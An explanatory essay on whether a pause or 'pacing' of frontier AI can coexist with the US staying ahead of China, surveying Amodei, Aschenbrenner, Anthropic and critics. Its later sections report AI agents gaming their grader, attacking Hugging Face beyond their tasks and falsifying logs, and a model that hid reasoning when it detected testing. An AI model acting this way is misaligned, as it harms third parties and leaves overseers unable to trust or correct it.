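# Can a pause on advanced AI be reconciled with winning the AI race?

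## What do a pause and winning the AI race mean?

American politicians and AI companies disagree about whether the United States can slow its work on advanced AI and still stay ahead of China. The dispute became national news in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told his industry, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." President Trump replied two days later at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He added that America was leading China and that he wanted it to stay ahead.

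The disagreement is less clear-cut than it may first appear, because much of it depends on what people mean by slowing down and winning. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop building AI, and like Trump, he wants America ahead of China. It is also unclear from Trump's slogan what the winner would get.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time and the few companies that build them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. These companies need enormous amounts of compute: processing power, mostly from specialised chips, with which they train, study and run their models. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data, and the total computation that goes into it gives a fair idea of how powerful the model will be. The Future of Life Institute, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), relied on that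 link to explain how a pause could work in practice: it could cover every training run above some threshold of computation. (The Institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology.)

Because compute comes from chips, the United States can try to hold China back with export controls, which are legal limits on selling other countries advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls can also apply to finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely offline for several weeks to comply with export controls.

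A country short of chips can still copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs without repeating the original work. Amodei wants action against unauthorised distillation as well as limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable successors, which speeds up later progress. Some of this already happens. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes models that write software and analyse experiments for the people developing the next model, with humans still in charge. The worry is about a stage when humans contribute very little and each gain feeds the next. People on both sides of the dispute cite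 this prospect, since compounding progress could turn a small head start into a huge one, which is a reason to hurry, but could also outrun anyone's ability to check what the new systems do.

That last possibility leads to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. A small-scale warning came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. This was not loss of control in the full sense, because the damage was minimal and people stopped it, but Amodei fears the same behaviour in a much more capable system.

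### Five kinds of restraint

Proposals to slow AI differ considerably in what would stop and who would have to act, so an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

| Form of restraint | What stops | What may continue | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 proposal) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Other research, and use of models already on the market | All leading labs, with governments as a fallback |
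| Pacing | Nothing outright; frontier research runs below its maximum speed | Training and release | One company can begin; limits on everyone's speed need other companies and, in the end, rival governments |
| Release delay | Public access to a finished model | Internal development, even at full speed | One company, or a government that orders it |
| Conditional halt | Development at whoever made the promise, once a condition is met | Everything before that, and rivals' work afterwards | One company, in Amodei's version |
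| Ban on superintelligence | Work on AI far beyond human ability | Less powerful AI tools | Every country able to build it |

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was published on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories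 also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

This pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. The letter excludes "a pause on AI development in general", and the Institute explained a few days later that existing products and most research could carry on. The six months were also a minimum. The Institute admitted that the governance work would take longer and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for safely resuming them. A pause proposed now would have to draw the line at the models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

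Amodei prefers the word "pacing", which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The first step of his plan is for a company to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic has promised to do it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

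The term "pacing" was already in use. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the choice of word was one of the statement's cleverest features, because it let people sign who would have balked at "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". But the word's vagueness becomes a weakness when someone has to write a rule, because a company is pacing whether it works at 90% of its maximum speed or 10%.

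A release delay is much less demanding. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his suggestion that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Governments can force the same result. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers because officials had found capabilities in it like those that led to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. A delay keeps a dangerous tool from criminals for a while, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, because the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

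A conditional halt is a promise to stop if some condition is met. Amodei made one in a sequel to his essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise binds only Anthropic, which also decides when the condition is met. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice in time that it was wrong.

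Others want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which began collecting signatures in 2025 and now has well over 70,000, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. This amounts to a very long pause if those conditions can eventually be met, though people tend to describe it as a permanent ban, which it would be in effect if they never are. The statement names no enforcer, but in practice every capable country would have to take part, because a prohibition that bound only one would leave its rivals free to build superintelligence.

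Amodei (2026) supports pacing AI development but rejects a pause. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this reason seems to apply only to a pause by America, or by Anthropic, while China carries on, and not to a pause that everyone joins. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can make it safe, might also count against a universal pause, and Mowshowitz would like him to say whether they do. That seems a fair request, because refusing to pause while rivals continue is a different position from refusing even if they stop too, and only the first has much to do with a race.

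### Six things a country could win

Winning the AI race could mean at least six things, and a country could achieve some of them without the others.

Press coverage usually treats the race as a contest to build the model with the top scores on standard tests. This kind of lead can be short. In *The Race to What?*, an essay in a newsletter on education and AI, Bauschard (2026) imagines an American company whose model is the best in the world for a month, until a Chinese rival releases a stronger one. He doubts that the change in ranking would much affect what either country could do to the other.

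Being first to superintelligence is a much bigger prize. The race metaphor fits this goal best, because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and second place could then be worth nothing. A country might instead aim to have the most compute. This is mainly a means to other kinds of victory, since the same chips can train models and serve them to millions of users.

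*Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) describes the United States and China as pursuing different goals. The American strategy concentrates on the most advanced hardware and models, in the belief that superior capability brings lasting strategic advantage. China competes on models too, but puts more weight on widespread use, through fast adoption across its own economy and cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. It also exports its technology aggressively. If much of the developing world runs on Chinese systems, China gains influence over technical standards. Setting world standards is a form of winning that may not depend much on who has the most capable model.

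Military advantage depends on more than AI models. Bauschard notes that drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, none of which a better test score provides. He does describe a gap that would matter. If China had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, the lack of a defence would be serious. China's overall rank in AI would reveal little about that danger.

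One of Bauschard's hypothetical cases shows how two countries could each lead the race for a different prize. The United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while China has its system at work in more factories, vehicles, schools and hospitals. Both governments could truthfully say they were winning, the United States because it has the best model and China because its AI is more widely used.

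How much restraint would hurt a country's chances therefore depends on what winning means. A pause of the kind proposed in 2023 would stop the next generation of models but leave companies free to spread current ones through the economy. It would barely set a country back if winning means the widest use of AI, but could lose it the race if winning means reaching superintelligence first. A release delay has nearly the opposite effect, because the company loses customers and influence abroad but keeps its research lead, or even extends it.

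### Three versions of the compatibility claim

People who say that slowing down and winning are compatible may be making any of three claims. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

Version A holds that the United States can slow down without other countries doing the same and still stay ahead, though American companies might have to coordinate with one another. The argument depends on the size of the American lead, usually measured as the number of months China would need to match current American models. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is nine months and China continues at its current speed. If the United States stops for six months, three months of lead remain. If it works at half speed for a year, it gives up six months of progress and again keeps a three-month lead. In general, a country that runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for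 *T* months gives up (1 − *s*) × *T* months of its lead. People call it "spending the lead" when a country uses up some of its head start to work on safety and security instead of further advances.

Amodei accepts a limit of this kind. Bauschard reports that he thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Future of Life Institute argued more simply in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. Mowshowitz puts the lead higher than Amodei does, which would allow a longer slowdown. All of this assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, for example by distillation, they might also slow down when there is less to copy, and America would lose less of its lead than the formula suggests.

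In version B, rivals slow together. If both countries halt for six months, the follower ends the period as far behind as it began, so the pause depends on trust rather than the size of the lead. Each side would need to know that the other had slowed, and the follower would need some reason to accept a deal that keeps it in second place. Companies face a similar problem. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" even though more time would help everyone, as Business Standard reports. The 2023 signatories had the same problem in mind when they asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors.

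Version C makes slowing a condition of winning, because a country that builds a system nobody controls has not won. The Future of Life Institute was already making this argument in 2023, when it wrote that nobody "wins" by developing super-powerful and potentially uncontrollable AI. Even a country five years ahead would lose if its own system escaped its control. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this whenever China comes up, and of assuming that China could control AI as a weapon after warning that nobody may be able to control it. The charge is not quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases: Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and if they did not, they could use them to dominate the democracies.

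But Amodei's answer also exposes a gap in version C. If an uncontrolled Chinese system would be as dangerous to Americans as an uncontrolled American one, slowing American development removes only one of the two dangers. Someone who accepts version C still has to find a way to slow China, by agreement or by keeping chips and models from it, or hope that careful American developers can build defences against an uncontrolled system before a careless rival builds one.

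## Why do American leaders say the race must be won?

Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", is short for an argument that other people have set out in detail. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. A country that gets ahead in AI will stay ahead, or pull further away.
3. China would use that power to coerce its own people and other countries.
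4. China will not stop trying to get it.
5. So the United States must stay ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a more cautious version. Both treat a lead partly as a way to make AI safer, and neither argues for speed regardless of the consequences.

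### How much power AI would bring

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, because its owner could run billions of automated scientists day and night. He compares the result to the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. But the coalition had better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

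Aschenbrenner argues that even China's nuclear weapons might not protect it. He says better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This would be a decisive strategic advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that it would work, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked and hackers could not easily disable them. The professors also worry that a threatened country might launch a nuclear strike rather than wait for such a weapon to be ready. There is little evidence either way. Arbel and Tokson give a good reason to think that hacking alone would fail, but Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors don't depend on hacking, and nobody has built them yet.

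The first premise can be true without any of this. Anthropic gives the example of its own Mythos Preview model, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used the model to help them fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic also expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks.

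Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, thinks this is far too fast. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he notes that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. Ding argues that if three engineers had to reorganise their jobs this much, a whole army will need a long time to adapt.

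One reader replied that Ding had barely considered that AI might improve massively within a few years. The complaint is fair, because AI might help people adopt it, which electricity could not do. Ding's evidence also fits some uses of AI better than others. An army has to retrain and re-equip before AI changes how it fights, whereas a hacking unit may need little more than access to the model.

### Whether a lead lasts

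The argument that a lead in AI could last starts with chips. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better training methods, which get more out of every chip. As models take over more of the research, Anthropic expects this loop to speed up and a lead in compute to become a durable lead in AI. Aschenbrenner thinks that if recursive self-improvement goes quickly, a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from systems far above it.

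Arbel and Tokson reply that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computation reasoning before it answers. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But these depend on factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. They also doubt that self-improvement would produce runaway growth, because added compute tends to bring smaller and smaller gains and because hardware and electricity will eventually run short.

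People who favour racing mostly agree about the leaks. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could simply steal their methods, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers keep up by distilling American models and getting round export controls. Both want the government and the companies to stop these leaks. So the second premise, as its defenders state it, is that the lead will last if the United States adopts policies to protect it.

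Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race", because competition in AI has no finish line. This is a problem for Trump's slogan, but Anthropic makes much the same objection and still wants America to stay ahead. In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 pause letter, Prasad and Welch treat the missing finish line as a reason to race. Only the order at the end matters in a marathon, but in what they call an indefinite race, each side has to keep up at every moment because the other may attack whenever it is ahead. The competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War was a race of this kind. Prasad and Welch fear that if China drew level for a while, Xi Jinping might feel he had to move against Taiwan before the chance passed.

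This answer is clever, but it makes a short slowdown look less dangerous. By their own definition, either side can reverse a loss in an indefinite race, so the United States could win back the months it gave up. The danger over Taiwan also begins when China reaches parity, so shrinking the American lead from twelve months to nine would not by itself create it.

Ding thinks being first matters much less than using the technology widely. He argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, by spreading them through their economies, which takes decades. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls the contest a "diffusion marathon".

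Anthropic accepts that adoption matters, and warns that China could gain more from AI than the democracies do if it puts slightly weaker models to work faster in its economy and security services. Some people in Washington go further and argue that America's only advantage is at the frontier, so it must not slow down there.

It is unclear whether China is better at adoption. Ding says that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which suggests that they are slow to take up new software. Chan (2026) reports in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Both can be true, because a free model may be popular with programmers around the world while ordinary Chinese firms use it little. But if Ding is right about adoption and about the decades it takes,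 losing a few months at the frontier would do the United States very little harm.

### What China would do with a lead

Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass data collection against ethnic minorities. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic police force and army would never join a coup or a popular revolt, so a dictatorship that had them might last forever. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he rests his case on keeping a world in which people can still correct their mistakes, rather than on American values being better.

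This is probably the best-supported of the four premises as a claim about how the Chinese government might treat its own citizens, but it is harder to say what would happen abroad. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression around the world. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Chinese AI may likewise fail to turn democracies into dictatorships. This is a good answer to the fear that China will export repression along with its software, but not to the fear that a militarily dominant China would threaten its neighbours.

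An American lead would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with superintelligence would be strongly tempted to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will prevent it. But soldiers who never disobey would remove a check on an American president as well as on a Chinese one. Arbel and Tokson add that the United States could win permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A Chinese lead still looks worse, because courts, elections and a free press give Americans some chance of noticing and reversing an abuse of power. How much worse depends on whether those institutions would survive superintelligence.

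Another reason Anthropic prefers an American lead is that Chinese developers seem less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any results from safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This difference concerns misuse by criminals and provides little evidence about which country's companies are more likely to lose control of their systems.

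### What China is trying to build

Chinese experts have shown little sign of wanting to stop. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said development comes first, and regulators should restrict only systems able to change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design. China would therefore probably carry on if the United States slowed down alone. China's goal is less clear. If it mainly wants better factory robots, it may not be close to winning a race to superintelligence.

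The dispute is largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents evidence that China is pursuing it. The state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan, however, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other industries, and that AGI is not their goal.

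Qian takes a position between these two in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a goal to "explore pathways" towards AGI, but the goal does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Many leading Chinese scientists believe that general intelligence will require robots that learn by acting in the physical world. This route is slower than having AI write the code for its successors, but it suits China, which has many factories and too few advanced chips.

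Qian also warns against judging Chinese companies by what they say about AGI. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American company might have called this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but MiniMax did not use the term. Others have since spoken more openly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

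Aschenbrenner would say that China's present aims hardly matter, because he expects its government to mobilise once it sees what AI can do, as Google did after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Google looked far behind at the time because it had not yet bet heavily on the same technology, but a year and a half later it was a serious competitor. Arbel and Tokson worry that American talk of a race could itself lead China to mobilise, since each country will see the other's investment as a threat and invest more in response.

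The evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants to apply AI, while some Chinese companies are trying to build the most advanced AI as fast as their chips allow. If so, a short American slowdown is unlikely to let China build superintelligence first. A long one would be riskier because the Chinese government would have time to change its priorities.

### The lead as a safety margin

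Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both conclude that America must stay ahead, partly for reasons other than power. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to stop for six months or so while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, to make sure they can control them. A country with a two-year lead could stop that long and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would probably rush on for fear of its rival. He wants a large lead so that America can "cash in" part of it for safety.

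He has little hope for a treaty before then, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would wait until the United States was clearly winning and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

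Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. In the second, loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has also adopted AI quickly at home and sells cheap systems abroad. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, so the United States would have to widen it to reach the first scenario.

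Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best if the United States negotiated from a position of strength. A large lead would give the United States bargaining power over AI rules and other matters. The lead would also ease some of the pressure on companies to release models without enough testing, and on governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

Ding doubts that a larger lead makes the world safer. He also points out that tighter chip controls, which Anthropic wants in order to build the lead, could damage the cooperation that the lead is meant to encourage. Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar difficulty, because he would offer the deal just when China's leaders could see that they were about to lose. He recognises that they might be tempted to sabotage American projects instead. They would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that might soon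 be able to disarm them.

A more practical problem is that nobody has said how large the lead should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people argued that America should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably. None of them had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough. Without a figure, or at least some way of deciding, America could keep extending its lead for the sake of safety and never use it to slow down.

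### When even a small slowdown would be unacceptable

The four premises give the United States good reason to prefer being ahead to being behind. They don't show that losing, say, three months would be unacceptable. That conclusion requires stronger versions of all four premises to be true.

For winning the race to be essential, a lead of a few months would have to be decisive. Superintelligence would have to give its owner overwhelming power almost at once, leaving a rival a few months behind no time to catch up or defend itself. If the benefits come through decades of adoption, a three-month delay hardly matters.

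The American lead would also have to be so small that a three-month pause could let China catch up or pull ahead. If the United States had the lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, it would still be 9 to 21 months ahead after stopping completely for three months. China would also have to be pursuing superintelligence and be able to keep up its pace with fewer new American models to copy.

Finally, a Chinese lead would have to be bad enough to outweigh whatever safety the slowdown bought. Suppose that slowing down raises the chance of China getting ahead by Δ*p* and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by Δ*q*. Let *H* be how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one, and *D* how bad the catastrophe would be. The slowdown does more harm than good only if

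Δ*p* × *H* > Δ*q* × *D*.

If, for illustration, a slowdown raised China's chances of taking the lead by five percentage points and cut the risk of catastrophe by one, it would be a mistake only if a Chinese lead were more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring a permanent worldwide dictatorship might well think it is that bad, but someone who expects only unfair trade rules and pressure on China's neighbours would not, at least if the catastrophe is human extinction.

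Aschenbrenner accepts most of these stronger premises, and even he wants to keep six months in reserve for safety. His view does suggest a different argument against slowing down today, which is that the same six months might improve safety more later, when the systems are more dangerous and researchers can study them directly. But that argument is about when to use the lead, and it assumes that America can give up some of it without losing the race.

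## Why slow down, and what would the time be used for?

Aschenbrenner would save his six months for the moment when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. Amodei thinks that moment is close enough to start slowing down now. The case for restraint, like the case for racing, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities faster than their developers are learning to control them.
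2. AI is doing more of the work of building AI, which may widen this gap.
3. Developers and governments can turn extra time into safety.
4. That safety is worth what the delay costs.
5. So AI development should slow down.

People who favour pacing and people who want a ban mostly agree on the first two premises, but they disagree about how much time the third requires. A year or two is a lot of time only if researchers nearly know how to make advanced AI safe.

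### Whether control is falling behind

Amodei came to this view recently. In 2025 he wrote of AI progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

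The attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it in detail. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its small team spent six days inside OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. They organised projects to fool the program that would score them, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

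Developers rely on keeping agents apart, limiting their tasks and reading records of their actions. All three safeguards failed to some extent. The agents studied how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

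This evidence warrants caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards, so customers were not using the same systems. METR had far more material than it could read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never wanted, but it doesn't support his timetable, which depends on how quickly agents' abilities grow.

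The tests meant to catch such behaviour are also getting less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how outside researchers tested OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

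Some people at OpenAI share the concern. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The first premise therefore looks fairly strong, although nobody has a single measure of control to compare with the measures of capability.

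### Whether progress is about to run away

The second premise is harder to judge, because AI is better at some parts of research than at others. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes exponential growth in the software tasks that models can complete. In one of Anthropic's experiments, which tests how much faster they can make AI training run, models now clearly beat humans given the same amount of time. Models also seem to be gaining research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth trying, but the evidence is less clear.

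This matters because the slowest part of a project limits the speed of the whole. Suppose programming takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before, so the pace of progress less than doubles. For a runaway acceleration, AI would have to speed up nearly everything, including the choice of experiments and the wait for their results.

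*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting in November that AI cannot yet build its successor, and its successor's successor, without humans. Amodei thinks it may be able to soon. Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks it could happen in 2027.

The case for slowing down doesn't depend on runaway acceleration, however. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 50% faster, the gap between them still widens. The employees who signed the July statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, called the effect of automated research hard to predict and warned only of "a real risk" that it will outrun people's understanding and control. A modest acceleration would leave more time to prepare than Amodei fears, but it wouldn't justify doing nothing.

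### How Amodei would slow things down

The outside evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, and CzechCrunch reports that they could publish their findings without the company editing them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

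All of this is meant to let rivals and governments check whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down, but none of it slows a company down.

The slowing starts with the second step, coordination among companies in democracies. CzechCrunch describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a model that could escape from ordinary containment, for instance, would need certification before the company went further. Competitors who agreed to hold back might look like a cartel, so Amodei wants the American government to oversee the agreement and exempt it from antitrust law.

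Critics doubt that anyone could write good rules for this. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on how fast it advances hard to enforce. Checkpoints partly avoid this problem because they depend on whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing. But they need reliable tests, and Astra's behaviour suggests that a model might hide the ability being tested. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies can use for AI research, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

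The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin the final step, global coordination, with narrow agreements, such as mandatory testing of powerful models before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A shared limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement might follow.

### What the time would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things and sometimes do, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

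Much of that time would go to alignment research, including work such as investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists steps for finding out why the agents behaved as they did. Researchers would have to run the same models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier cases of such behaviour and interview the staff. They might also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This experiment could show what caused the problem, but it requires retraining a model, which takes time and compute.

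Some of the time would also go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. This work matters more now that models can recognise tests, because researchers who could see what a model was computing would not have to rely on its behaviour. Better tests might also help, but their designers would have to keep ahead of models' growing ability to recognise them.

Security is better understood. The agents in July communicated through a shared software store that was never designed to keep its users apart, and fixing that requires careful engineering more than scientific discovery. Amodei calls this sort of care "operational excellence".

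He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Legislatures work slowly, so even a year might help.

There is little direct evidence that extra time speeds up safety work. METR's own investigation offers a little. Its team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it back twice, and on the last visit provided a much more complete set of transcripts to fill gaps the team had pointed out. METR believes this greatly improved the report. The Astra case is less encouraging. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, but still released a model that testers could not vouch for. Time helped people learn more in both cases, but finding a possible safety problem does not fix it.

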